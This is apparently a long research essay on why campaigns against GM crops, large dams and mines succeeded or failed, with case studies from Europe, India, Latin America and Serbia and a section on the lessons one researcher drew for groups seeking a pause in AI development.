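A small minority of shoppers can be enough to make a supermarket drop GM ingredients. Suppose a chain sells £10 billion of groceries a year and keeps 20 pence of each pound of sales after paying its suppliers. If 2% of its sales would move to a GM-free competitor, the chain stands to lose £40 million a year. If non-GM soy and corn ingredients would cost it an extra £10 million, it should switch, even though the other 98% of its sales are safe. Shoppers have no reason to push for keeping GM ingredients, because weedkiller-resistant soy saves work for the farmer but gives them no benefit they would notice. The chain has less reason to switch if shoppers have no GM-free competitor to go to, or if they cannot tell which products contain GM ingredients.

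Retailers made the political shift hard to reverse, but they didn't start it, since Austria's ban came a year before the supermarket Iceland's announcement. British support for GM food had recovered to 44% by 2010, but the industry had already reorganized its supply. Labels had a similar effect elsewhere. Guerrero writes that most food manufacturers in Spain, the EU country most open to GM crops, have removed GM ingredients to avoid labeling them.

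Europeans kept GM crops off their fields and mostly off their ingredient lists, but they still imported large amounts to feed livestock such as pigs and chickens. Spain's livestock farmers, for example, depend on GM soy from the United States, Brazil and Argentina. EU law does not require a label on meat or milk from animals that ate GM feed.

### How a minority of governments stopped approvals

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU applied to one member state. If that country's authority supported the application but other countries objected, the Commission consulted its scientists and put a draft approval to a committee of national officials. The approval needed a qualified majority, a threshold well above half. If it failed there, it went to the Council of national ministers. If the ministers did not reach a qualified majority for or against it within three months, the Commission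 could decide alone.

In 1999 the EU's 15 member states had 87 votes between them, with more for larger countries. A qualified majority required 62, so any group with 26 could block one. That June, five governments declared that they would seek to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing GM products. France and Italy had 10 votes each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2, for a total of 30, which was enough to block a qualified majority. Seven more governments, with 39 votes, stated that they would not authorize any GM product until it had been shown to do no harm. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration. Both texts are in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), published by Europaudvalget, the Danish parliament's European affairs committee.

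Nobody enacted a moratorium. A British minister told Parliament that the Council's lawyers had advised that suspending the existing law was not possible (Hansard, 1999). Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin of the Greens, told reporters that the declaration would be a de facto moratorium, though ministers could not legally call it one (Down To Earth, *Moratorium on GMOS*, 1999). A Commission spokesman told The Independent that it would only describe current practice, since "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products."

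The EU approved no new GM product for about five and a half years, from October 1998 until May 19, 2004, when it allowed imports of a sweet corn called Bt11. From June 1999 the halt was openly declared policy. Accounts differ on the dates because they measure different things. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) dates the last approval of a GM crop to April 1998. The Commission's memo gives October 1998, probably because it counts GM carnations approved that month. The World Trade Organization (WTO) later put the moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, but the second date is only when the WTO set up its panel of judges. For crops that farmers can plant, the halt has hardly ended. MON810 was approved in 1998, and the only later approval, for a starch potato in 2010, led to no lasting cultivation.

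Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004) lists how each country voted on the sweet corn, and the vote shows how the halt on imports ended.

| Position on April 26, 2004 | Countries | Votes (62 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| For | Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Finland, Sweden, United Kingdom | 35 |
| Against | Denmark, Greece, France, Luxembourg, Austria, Portugal | 29 |
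| Abstained | Belgium, Germany, Spain | 23 |

Supporters of the corn fell 27 votes short of the majority they needed, and the Commission approved it on its own authority, a power it had held throughout the halt. A minority of governments could prevent a majority, but they could keep products out for years only because the Commission was unwilling to overrule them. By 2004 the labeling rules were in force, and the United States, Canada and Argentina had sued. The health commissioner, David Byrne, could now say that safety was not in doubt and that the matter was "a question of consumer choice."

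Member states have remained deadlocked since the halt ended. They failed to deliver an opinion on a GM maize in April 2026 and again on appeal in June (European Parliament resolution, 2026). On June 29 the Commission authorized one GM maize and renewed its approval of two other crops, all three for food and animal feed only (ZHAW's *Commission authorises and renews use of three safe genetically modified crops*, 2026).

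The number of open-field trials in Europe also fell, from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Activists had made trials more expensive by tearing up test plots, but companies also had little reason to run trials when they had no prospect of approval. It isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the decline each cause explains.

### The American test

American opponents made similar arguments, but Schurman and Munro judge that they had a negligible effect in the late 1990s. The retail explanation accounts for this fairly well. GM foods carried no label in the United States, because the Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that they needed no special treatment. National manufacturers' brands filled more of the shelves in American stores, and American shoppers cared more about price and convenience. By 1999 more than half of American soybeans were GM, and grain handlers mixed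 them with the rest. A British chain could buy soy from Brazil, where GM varieties were still illegal, but an American chain would have had to set up a separate supply of non-GM soy.

A trigger event did not change much in the United States either. In September 2000 activists found traces of StarLink, a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products and StarLink disappeared, but farmers kept adopting other GM corn. StarLink had far more to do with GM food than mad cow disease did, so the difference between the American and European outcomes must lie in the circumstances surrounding these events. Opponents later turned to labels. Californians narrowly rejected a labeling requirement in 2012. Vermont adopted one, but Congress preempted it in 2016 with a milder national rule.

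Two GM crops did stall in the United States. McDonald's and other large potato buyers turned away from Monsanto's insect-resistant variety around 2000, and Monsanto withdrew it in 2001. On May 10, 2004, nine days before the EU approved Bt11 sweet corn, Monsanto also shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat on which it had already spent heavily. The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004) reported that the company pointed to a drop of nearly 25% in North American spring wheat acreage since 1997. But farmers were worried about exports. The Canadian Wheat Board, which sold to over 70 countries, had warned that the crop would destroy premium markets (SeedQuest's *Canadian Wheat Board says Monsanto makes "right decision"* (2004)). Growers in Canada and the United States feared losing Europe and Japan, according to the Mail & Guardian, and Monsanto acknowledged that the market was not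 big enough. Shrinking acreage may have made the wheat less attractive to Monsanto, but it does not explain why farmers opposed a product that reportedly raised yields by 5% to 15%.

These exceptions are better evidence for the retail account than Britain is, because the country stays the same and only the market differs. American corn and soy go mostly into feed, fuel and processed ingredients, where the final customer never sees them. Consumers buy wheat as bread, and a few foreign buyers could refuse it, so European shoppers helped stop a crop in North Dakota that no American agency had banned.

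The same division appears worldwide. GM crops covered a record 216 million hectares in 2025, up 2.5% in a year (AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*). Soy, maize, cotton and canola make up most of that area. Opponents probably helped confine the technology largely to feed, fiber and oil, though they did not stop it as a whole. American regulators cleared a different GM wheat, from Argentina, only in 2024.

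### The trade ruling and the new gene-editing law

According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that the EU had imposed a moratorium, which the EU had denied. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute and held that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether GM products are safe (GMWatch's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues*).

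The ruling had little effect on what Europeans grew, and it could not make farmers plant GM seed or supermarkets stock GM food. The parties extended the deadline for compliance several times. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, then agreed a month later to suspend the request. In 2015 the EU gave its members an explicit right to ban GM cultivation without proving a risk. Only nine members, plus the Flemish part of Belgium, chose not to use it, and of those nine, only Spain and Portugal grow GM maize.

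A larger change came from inside the EU, which loosened its rules for plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs). These methods, mainly gene editing, alter a plant's own DNA or add genes from plants it could breed with. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council agreed on the new rules in December 2025. The Council adopted them on April 21, 2026 (ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026)), and Parliament approved them on June 17 (European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026)).

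The EU's new law on gene-edited crops treats plants much like conventional crops if their changes could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. Their seeds will carry a label but the food will not, according to the specialist blog post *EU council adopts new NGT regulation for gene edited crops*. A second category covers plants with more extensive changes. Governments may still forbid farmers to grow these, and organic farmers may use neither kind (ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*). Most of the rules will apply from mid-2028. The law does not change how the EU regulates older GM crops, which contain genes from unrelated species. The EU has in effect let in a successor technology nearly thirty years after the halt on GM crops began. Without labels on the food, shoppers and supermarkets will lack the means they used to shut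 out the older crops.

### The dispute over Golden Rice

The sharpest argument that delay did harm concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries where people live mostly on rice. Researchers announced a first version in 2000, but farmers could not grow it commercially anywhere until the Philippines approved it in 2021. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million life years over the previous decade because of the delay, and they blamed opponents of the technology.

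That estimate assumes that the rice could have been ready early in the decade and that people would have eaten it. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed the first assumption in 2016, arguing that the rice was late mainly because it performed poorly in the field. The institute developing it had reported in 2014 that a leading version yielded less than local varieties. But strict regulation also slowed the research, so the technical and political causes overlap. Responsibility is clearer for the most recent delay. In April 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit in a case brought by Greenpeace and farmers' groups.

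### Harrison's comparison with AI

In 2023 Charlie Harrison studied the European campaign against GM crops for lessons that could help groups such as PauseAI, which want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI models. During a summer research program of the Existential Risk Alliance, Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops and another ten on research about social movements, and surveyed six historians. This is a modest basis for conclusions, and Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, was less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history.

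Harrison chose GM crops because they alarmed the public without a disaster of their own. Harrison found no GM protests in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, whereas French opponents of nuclear power brought at least 40,000 to Malville and lost. The GM campaigners had sympathetic parties in government, national authorities with the power to act, and companies that feared losing sales. Harrison also rejected the common claim that the campaign was a front for protectionist farmers and businesses.

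Harrison concluded that protest might bring about a temporary American pause in AI development, but probably not soon, mainly because no party in power supported one and it was unclear whether any policymaker did. That judgment is now out of date, because members of Congress have introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. Harrison's view that the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s was probably stronger than the AI lobby is also out of date. Worldwide sales of GM seed were $2.3 billion in 1999. The capital spending that five AI companies planned for 2026 is about 360 times that, and still well over 100 times after inflation. Capital spending doesn't measure lobbying, but it shows how much more the companies now have to defend.

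Harrison doubted that local political power would help opponents of AI as it had helped opponents of GM crops, because a company facing strict rules in California could move to Texas. Harrison was writing about rules for training models, before the fight over data centers, where local refusals have mattered more. But a company whose data center is blocked can also take the project elsewhere.

Harrison's doubts about boycotts have held up best. AI companies were deliberately losing money to build better models, people used AI in many different products, and many of those products were free. The GM case suggests another obstacle. Seed companies reached the public through a few supermarkets, which could drop GM ingredients without hurting their own business. Google and Microsoft build data centers and also sell AI directly to users, so for much of what they sell, campaigners have no independent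 retailer to win over.

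## How did campaigns against dams and mines stop projects?

Campaigners against GM food could urge shoppers to avoid certain brands, while opponents of dams had no brand to target but could often reach the lenders. A large dam costs a great deal to build before it brings in any money from water or electricity, and for much of the twentieth century poorer countries borrowed part of the cost from the World Bank, which its member governments own. The Bank had its own rules on resettlement and needed rich countries' legislatures to vote it new funds every few years. Villagers whose own government ignored them could therefore try to press the Bank through politicians in Washington or Tokyo.

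### The Narmada campaign

The Narmada flows west across central India to the Arabian Sea. In 1979 a tribunal settled a long dispute over its water and let the state of Gujarat build the Sardar Sarovar dam to a height of about 139 meters. Gujarat wanted the water for farms and homes in its dry north and west. Most of the villages that the reservoir would flood were upstream, in Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra, so the people who would lose their homes mostly voted in different states from those who would get the water. The World Bank agreed in 1985 to lend $450 million for the dam and its canals.

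The first campaigners wanted better resettlement. The tribunal had promised new land to farmers who lost theirs, and foreign charities pressed the Bank to hold the states to that promise. In late 1987 Gujarat went further and offered two hectares even to many families with no legal title. ARCH-Vahini, a local group that had fought for this, accepted the offer and began helping people move. But Medha Patkar, a social worker who had been organizing villages in Maharashtra, concluded that the states would never find enough land for everyone. From 1988 Patkar and allies in all three states opposed the dam itself, and their movement became known as the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement).

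The campaign then grew both in India and abroad. Tens of thousands of people rallied in the town of Harsud in September 1989. A month later, Indian activists testified before a subcommittee of the US Congress with help from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American group. Japan stopped lending money for the turbines in 1990, after Japanese environmentalists took up the cause. That December, several thousand people began marching to the dam. Police stopped them at the Gujarat border, where Patkar and a few others fasted for about three weeks.

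In June 1991 the Bank's president appointed an independent team to review the project, a step that Himal Southasian's *Executive directors do not heed independent review* described as unprecedented. Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, led the team, with the Canadian jurist Thomas Berger as deputy. Their report, delivered a year later, advised the Bank to step back. According to an internal World Bank memo, *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), Morse told reporters that the project had gone ahead without the data needed to judge people's needs or the environmental damage, and without consulting the people affected. He said their concerns "had been subordinated to the engineering and construction demands of the project."

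The Bank's managers accepted most of the findings but proposed to continue the project, provided that construction kept pace with resettlement. In October 1992, Morse and Berger protested in a letter to the Bank's president that the managers' paper ignored or misrepresented their main findings (Independent Review, 1992). The Government of Gujarat defended the project in its reply to the review. It praised the studies and designs that planners had produced within three years and proposed using the same procedures elsewhere in India.

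By now, hundreds of citizens' groups around the world were threatening to lobby against government funding for the Bank, McCully (1992) reported in *Cracks in the Dam*. Directors from several rich countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, wanted to suspend the loans, but the majority on the board gave India until March 31, 1993, to meet a list of targets. Progress was uneven, and two days before the deadline India avoided a public suspension by asking the Bank to cancel the remaining $181.5 million of its $200 million loan.

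*Muddy waters* (Wade, 2011) reports that the Bank had never before ended an agreement over resettlement or the environment. It describes nearly a decade of conflict inside the Bank between the India division and the staff responsible for resettlement. This is a clear case of political mediation, since the protesters gave officials who already had doubts a winning argument. It suggests that the same protests would have achieved less against a lender with no resettlement staff.

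The World Bank's withdrawal made the dam more expensive but did not stop construction. Gujarat paid with its own budget and by selling bonds to the Indian public. One bond, issued in 1993, cost 3,600 rupees and promised 111,000 rupees after twenty years, or nearly 19% a year. Prices in India were rising quickly, so the real cost was a good deal lower, but it was still far more than the World Bank charged.

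The Narmada Bachao Andolan, a movement against India's Sardar Sarovar dam, delayed the project with a lawsuit but did not stop it. The movement went to the Supreme Court in 1994, and from 1995 the court kept the wall at about 80 meters for some four years. In October 2000, two of the three judges let construction continue in stages, each conditional on resettling the people it displaced. The government approved the full height in 2014, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the dam in September 2017.

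Campaigners and officials still disagree about how many people the project displaced. River Resource Hub's *New Independent Review Documents Failure of Narmada River Dam*, a campaign group's account from before the dam was finished, said the total would exceed 300,000. Morse's team had estimated that at least 100,000 people lived in the reservoir area and that the canals would affect another 140,000, so much of the disagreement is about whether to count farmers who lost land to a canal. The campaign won better terms for some of these people and delayed the project by years, but it did not stop the dam.

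It did lead the World Bank to create an Inspection Panel in 1993, to which people harmed by a project can complain directly. The first complaint concerned Arun III, a dam planned in Nepal, and in 1995 the Bank dropped that project too. Nepal, unlike India, could not replace the money, and nobody built a dam at the site for more than twenty years. An Indian state-owned company began building a larger version in 2018. Losing a lender seems to stop a dam for as long as the borrower cannot find other funding.

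### Allies abroad and democracy at home

Sanjeev Khagram's *Dams and Development* (2004) offers the best-known explanation of when such campaigns succeed. It follows the Narmada dispute and compares India with Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Lesotho and China. Khagram argues that opponents changed dam building most where they had both allies abroad who could pressure lenders and spread new standards on human rights and the environment, and enough democracy at home to organize, sue and vote.

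Opponents of China's Three Gorges dam had foreign support but no court or election through which they could stop it. Foreign environmentalists campaigned against the dam, the World Bank did not fund it, and in 1996 the American export credit agency declined to support it. Within China, about a third of the delegates to the normally obedient parliament had voted against the dam or abstained in 1992. But the government had already jailed the journalist Dai Qing, the dam's best-known critic, for ten months. The builders finished the dam and moved more than a million people.

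Khagram's argument explains the World Bank's withdrawal from Narmada better than it explains the outcome for the dam. India met both of his conditions, yet Sardar Sarovar was built to its full height. One reason is that democracy also lets people who want a dam influence the decision. Gujarat's voters far outnumbered the villagers in the reservoir area, every major party in the state backed the project, and supporters held large rallies. A local majority greatly helps opponents when the people who bear the costs live in the same place as the people who decide, which was not the case at Narmada.

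Builders were starting far fewer large dams by the 1990s than in the 1970s. Khagram credits opponents with much of this decline, but cost is a rival explanation, as it is for nuclear power. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 245 dams in *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) and found that they cost on average 96% more than planned. Rich countries had also used up most of their best sites. The decline would probably have happened without protest, but more slowly.

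In 1998 the World Bank and the conservation organization IUCN set up the World Commission on Dams to find standards that both sides could accept. Its twelve members included Patkar and the chief executive of ABB, a company that supplied equipment for dams. They reported in November 2000 that dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people and that the 81 dams with cost data ran an average of 56% over budget. They recommended that planners compare alternatives before choosing a dam and that indigenous peoples have the right to refuse consent. All twelve signed the report, although Patkar added a comment that it did not go far enough.

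The recommendations were not binding. India and China rejected them, and the World Bank declined to make them a condition of its loans. The Bank soon returned to funding dams and raised its hydropower lending from less than $250 million a year in the early 2000s to over $1 billion in 2008.

By then borrowers could also get loans elsewhere. The campaign group International Rivers counted about 300 dams in some 70 countries that Chinese companies or banks were helping to build by 2012. *A global boom in hydropower dam construction* (Zarfl, Lumsdon and colleagues, 2015) found at least 3,700 dams of more than one megawatt planned or under construction. Egypt objected to Ethiopia's huge dam on the Blue Nile and the usual international lenders stayed away, so the Ethiopian government raised most of the roughly $5 billion at home, partly by selling bonds to its own citizens. The dam opened in September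 2025. The campaigns of the 1980s and 1990s had raised standards at some lenders, but part of the business moved to others that the campaigns could not influence.

Opponents of the HidroAysén dams in Chile won even though the project had no public lender they could pressure. Two private companies planned five dams on two rivers in Patagonia, with 2,750 MW of capacity and a power line of nearly 2,000 kilometers to carry the electricity north. A regional commission approved the dams in May 2011. Within days, tens of thousands of people marched in Santiago, and a newspaper poll found that 74% of Chileans opposed the project. The Supreme Court rejected the opponents' lawsuits in 2012, but soon afterwards one of the companies called for a halt to work on the power line, saying the project lacked broad political support. President Michelle Bachelet's ministers revoked the permit in June 2014, and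 the companies gave up in 2017.

The power line was a second weak point, because the dams were useless without it and it needed its own permit. Solar power also became cheap in Chile during those years, so HidroAysén might eventually have failed anyway. But the campaign delayed the project until a cheaper alternative arrived, and such a delay is very useful to opponents of any technology whose alternatives are getting cheaper.

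### What conflict costs a mine

Most large mines today rely on private money, so opponents have had to raise the company's costs directly. A mine has to be where the ore is. The company spends years exploring, then often billions of dollars on construction, before it earns anything from selling metal.

In *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) investigated how much conflict with local people costs mining, oil and gas companies. They held 45 confidential interviews, mostly with people who worked on finance, law or sustainability in the industry, and studied 50 projects around the world where conflicts had occurred. Because all 50 had a conflict, the study can show how conflict costs companies money but not how common conflicts are at mines.

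The most quoted result is that a large mine costing $3 billion to $5 billion to build lost about $20 million for each week of delayed production. A year's delay would therefore cost about $1 billion, roughly a fifth to a third of the original investment. These losses are in net present value, which counts money earned later as worth less than money earned now. Most of the sales are postponed rather than lost, because the ore is still in the ground.

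A loss of $20 million a week is plausible only for a very profitable mine. At a discount rate of 10%, postponing income by one week reduces its present value by about 0.18%, so a finished mine would need future operating profits worth about $11 billion to lose that much. If the mine cost $4 billion to build and opponents delayed it before construction, the company would postpone that spending as well as the income, and the loss would fall to about $13 million a week. Delay therefore hurts a company more after it has built the mine, but by then the company also has the most reason to fight, and a government that cancels the project faces the largest claim for compensation.

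Smaller costs, such as the time managers spend on a conflict, can also add up. Franks and colleagues found that companies overlooked this cost most often, while the largest losses came from expansions and new projects the companies could no longer pursue. They also found that conflicts were more likely to end a project during planning and construction than after it opened. The companies supplied these figures themselves, and their sustainability staff have a reason to stress the cost of conflict because it helps them get their managers' attention.

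Mining companies were already calling this problem "social risk." *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation* traces the term's popularity to the mining industry in the early 2000s. It also reports a common criticism that the term mixes up risks to the business with risks to the people nearby and puts the business first. A company that considers only its own risk may spend money on better security guards when residents are worried about their water.

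### Local votes in Peru and Argentina

Tambogrande, a town in northern Peru, sits on top of gold and copper, in a valley where farmers grow limes and mangoes on irrigated land. Around 2000 a small Canadian company, Manhattan Minerals, proposed an open pit that would have forced thousands of residents to move. Protesters burned company property in February 2001. A month later a gunman killed Godofredo García Baca, a farmer who helped lead the opposition. The campaigners then changed tactics and asked the town council to hold a vote. They also won support in Lima, where people had no stake in the valley, by arguing that without Tambogrande's limes there would be no ceviche, Peru's national dish of raw fish in lime juice.

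In June 2002 about 94% of voters rejected the mine. The national government said the vote had no legal force. But Manhattan was a small company with no mine in production, and it had to raise the money from investors, who could now see how widely the town opposed the project. In December 2003 the Peruvian state mining company ended Manhattan's option, saying the company had not shown that it had the required $100 million in assets or the capacity to process enough ore. Metal prices were low in those years, and Manhattan might have failed to find a partner even without the vote, but the vote probably made it harder.

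Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, followed Tambogrande's example in March 2003 and held a vote on a gold mine, which 81% opposed. The vote had no more legal force than Tambogrande's, but the province restricted open-pit mining soon afterwards. In December 2021, nearly nineteen years after the vote, provincial legislators opened part of Chubut to mining again. People rioted in the provincial capital to defend the 2003 result, and the legislators repealed the new law within a week.

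### A national revolt in Panama

Cobre Panamá is a far larger case. The Canadian company First Quantum opened this copper mine near Panama's Caribbean coast in 2019 after spending billions of dollars. It came to account for 75% of the country's exports and 5% of its economic output, according to Teletica's *Panamá negociará con firma canadiense para reactivar cuestionada mina de cobre* (2026).

In October 2023 the legislature approved a new contract for the mine, and the president signed it the same day. Unions, teachers, students and indigenous groups blocked roads across the country for weeks. Fishermen blocked the mine's port with their boats, cutting off coal for its power plant, and First Quantum had to stop production. The legislature banned new mining concessions in early November. On November 28 the Supreme Court struck down the contract, and the government ordered the mine to close.

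The legal arguments did not depend on the protests, but the court's second ruling had immediate effects because politicians could not ignore it while the roads were blocked. The same court had ruled against the mine's earlier contract in 2017, when there were no mass protests, and governments let the company build the mine and run it for years while they negotiated a replacement contract.

Three years later the mine is still closed, but it may reopen. A government commission recommended talks on a new agreement that would pay for closing the site, though it set no date for the closure. La Estrella de Panamá's *‘Abrir para cerrar’* (2026) summed up the idea in its headline as "open in order to close." On November 16, 2026, President José Raúl Mulino ordered formal talks, and a week later officials were due to hold their first official meeting with the company since the order. The government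 said this did not signal an imminent decision, but First Quantum's shares rose 6% that morning, according to The Straits Times' *Panama government, First Quantum restart negotiations on Cobre Panama mine* (2026).

The money already spent on the mine helped the protesters in 2023, because an idle mine loses so much money, but it now helps the company. Teletica puts the compensation claims against Panama at about $27 billion, or 30% of its annual economic output. First Quantum has paused its own claim while it waits for a decision, and can revive it if the talks fail. Some nearby residents also want the mine to reopen because they need the jobs.

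Mulino has to find a legal way around the 2023 ban on new concessions without setting off another revolt. *Panama Mine Talks Promise Public Input* (Williams, 2026) reports that the government has promised public comment under the Escazú Agreement, a Latin American treaty on access to environmental information and decisions. First Quantum said that a new deal must respect the constitution and national sovereignty (Newsroom Panama, *The Cobre Panamá Mine*, 2026). The company uses this language because of the protests, which were as much about sovereignty as about copper.

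### El Salvador's ban and its repeal

In March 2017 El Salvador became the first country to ban all metal mining. Opponents had spent more than a decade building support for the ban among farmers, the Catholic Church and both main parties, mainly by talking about water, which is scarce and badly polluted there. Presidents from rival parties had already refused permits for years. The company behind the largest proposed gold mine demanded about $250 million in compensation, but in 2016 an international tribunal rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $8 million towards the country's legal costs.

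El Salvador's mining ban lasted less than eight years. President Nayib Bukele said in late 2024 that the country had enormous gold reserves, and the legislature voted on December 23 to repeal the ban, with 57 of its 60 members in favor. A university poll that month found that most Salvadorans thought their country unsuitable for mining. Public opinion had changed much less than the country's political institutions. Bukele's party held 54 of the 60 seats, and he had replaced the judges of the constitutional court in 2021, so opponents had no institution left that could block the repeal.

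El Salvador had no large mining industry to lobby to bring mining back, just as Denmark has no nuclear industry. But El Salvador still had gold in the ground, so a government short of money could always reconsider mining it.

### Jadar, stopped twice

Rio Tinto, the world's second-largest mining company, found a new lithium mineral in western Serbia's Jadar valley in 2004 and planned a mine there to supply makers of electric car batteries. Protesters blocked roads and bridges across Serbia in late 2021, and in January 2022, a few months before an election, the government revoked the plans for the mine. In July 2024 Serbia's constitutional court overturned that decision. The government revived the project within days and signed an agreement on lithium with the European Union. Large crowds protested again in August.

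In November 2025 Rio Tinto put Jadar into "care and maintenance," which means it keeps the site but stops developing it. Managers wrote in an internal memo that they could not sustain the spending "given the lack of progress in permitting," according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Rio Tinto mothballed Jadar Project* (2025). Kekic (2025), in *Rio Tinto postpones Serbia lithium project amid permitting delays*, called the decision a blow to Europe's hopes for a local lithium supply.

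Protest was only one of the pressures on Rio Tinto. Lithium prices were about 85% below their 2022 peak, and a new chief executive was cutting costs. But the company had recently bought another lithium company for $6.7 billion and was still investing heavily in a lithium mine in Argentina, as Balkan Green Energy News notes. Low prices explain why Rio Tinto wanted to spend less on lithium, and the trouble over permits is the most likely reason it chose to make the savings in Serbia. The effect on the world's lithium supply may be small, since the company can mine in Argentina instead.

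Jadar's prospects got worse in 2026. After two years, the EU agreement had still produced no mine (DTT-NET's *EU - Serbia deal on massive lithium project still a dead-paper* (2026)). On October 25 a list organized by students won 140 of the 250 seats in parliament, against 103 for the list led by former president Aleksandar Vučić (Xinhua's *Serbia's student-led list wins parliamentary election with 140 seats* (2026)). The students' candidates included Zlatko Kokanović, a farmer from the Jadar valley. He told a crowd of nearly 150,000 in Belgrade that Rio Tinto would never dig, according to Latorre's *Revolta contra el pla extractiu de Rio Tinto a Sèrbia* (2026). Before the election he promised to seek a permanent ban on lithium and boron mining (Nova srpska politička misao's *Zlatko Kokanović*).

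The campaign against the lithium mine supplied experienced activists and some of the anger at the government, but it did not trigger the protests that brought the students to power. Those began when a railway station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad in 2024 and killed 16 people, as Euronews' *Serbia's students enter parliament after historic vote ousted Vučić* (2026) reports. Modern Diplomacy's opinion piece *Jadar's Reckoning* (2026) therefore overstates the campaign's role when it says in its subtitle that the new majority "was built to stop" the lithium project.

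Rio Tinto's Jadar lithium project in Serbia is suspended, but parliament has not yet banned it and the company still owns the land. Serbia still had no new government on December 3, though the deputy speaker of parliament hoped for one by the end of the year (European Western Balkans, *Serbia's new government could be formed by the end of the year*, 2026). Environmentalists have filed a criminal complaint over permissions that the mining minister signed between 2016 and 2020 (Balkan Green Energy News, *Serbian environmentalists file criminal complaint about Rio Tinto's lithium project Jadar*).

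### Violence against opponents

Many people suffered in these campaigns. *Environmental conflicts and defenders* (Scheidel, Del Bene et al., 2020) analyzed 2,743 conflicts over mines, dams, plantations and other projects. Opponents faced criminal charges or similar legal harassment in 20% of the conflicts and physical violence in 18%, and at least one opponent was murdered in 13%. All three were more common in conflicts involving indigenous people.

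The conflicts come from the Environmental Justice Atlas, an online database. According to *Network effects in environmental justice struggles*, a study of 346 mining conflicts from the same database, the information comes from academics, civil society groups and individuals who support environmental justice movements, and moderators check it. These contributors are more likely to notice a conflict in which someone dies than one that ends quietly at a planning meeting. The percentages therefore describe only recorded conflicts, and the true rates across all disputed projects are probably lower.

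The campaign group Global Witness counts individual victims instead. It recorded 146 people killed or missing in 2024 for defending land or the environment, and 2,253 since 2012. It linked more of the 2024 cases to mining than to any other industry. These totals are probably too low, because many killings in remote areas go unreported.

Repressing opponents does not always help a project. In Honduras, Berta Cáceres led indigenous Lenca people against the Agua Zarca dam. A soldier shot dead another protest leader in 2013, and the Chinese builder left. In March 2016 gunmen murdered Cáceres at home. The Dutch and Finnish development banks financing the dam had heard Lenca objections for years and kept paying, but after the murder they suspended their loans, and in 2017 they withdrew completely. A court later convicted the former head of the dam company of helping to plan the murder.

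Governments have also used the courts against campaigners. In January 2023 Salvadoran police arrested five veterans of the campaign against mining and accused them of a murder during the civil war of the 1980s. A court cleared them in October 2024, two months before the country repealed its mining ban, though prosecutors appealed. Whether or not the charge was true, the case occupied some of the country's most experienced organizers when the ban was most at risk.

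### What the lender and the ore body gave opponents

People with little power in their own country could also take their case to an outside lender, which had written rules and funders who had to face voters. These appeals stopped dams in countries that could not find the money elsewhere, such as Nepal. In India, which could pay for its own dam, they mostly added cost and delay. They have become less useful as other lenders have appeared.

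Manhattan Minerals could not move its proposed Tambogrande mine to a friendlier town, because the ore was there, whereas a data center developer can often build in the next county. Local refusal could therefore end the project, and every week of delay cost the company money. But the ore remains after a company leaves, and opponents in Panama, El Salvador and Serbia have had to defend their victories each time mineral prices, the government or the court changed.

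## What separates the campaigns that won from those that lost?

The reactors, crops, dams and mines described so far all had opponents, and many are well known because the opponents won or came close. They are therefore a poor sample for working out why campaigns succeed. The sociologist Doug McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, warns that researchers who study only large, visible movements will always find some threat or opportunity that seems to explain them. They miss the places where the same threat produced no movement.

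### How often opponents stop a project

McAdam and Hilary Boudet looked for places where they would expect a protest movement, whether or not one had formed. Between 2006 and 2011 they studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed large energy projects that needed a full federal environmental review. Only one community produced a movement, and it had 24 of the 28 protests across all 20 communities. None of the 28 led to an arrest, an injury or any damage. In almost a third of the communities, residents came to see the project as a welcome source of jobs.

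Even such mild opposition seemed to matter. McAdam and Boudet (2012) report in *Does Opposition Matter?* that a community's failure to organize was enough on its own to explain why regulators approved a project. Organized opposition was an important part of why regulators rejected others, though not enough by itself. Whether a company eventually built its project depended mainly on the energy market, and much less on opposition. Many of the proposals were terminals for importing liquefied natural gas, and the American shale boom soon made those imports unnecessary.

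The result about silence could have another explanation. Some communities keep quiet because they want the project, and regulators may approve it for the same reason.

Wind farms offer a larger sample. *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) used almost 36,000 news articles to look for opposition to wind projects between 2000 and 2016. It found opposition to 197 of 1,184 American projects (17%) and 41 of 231 Canadian ones (18%). The American share rose from 13% in the first half of the period to 19% in the second. Protests were small, with a median of 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada where articles gave a number. Large projects met more opposition, as did American projects in places with more white and fewer Hispanic residents. The Republican share of the vote made no difference.

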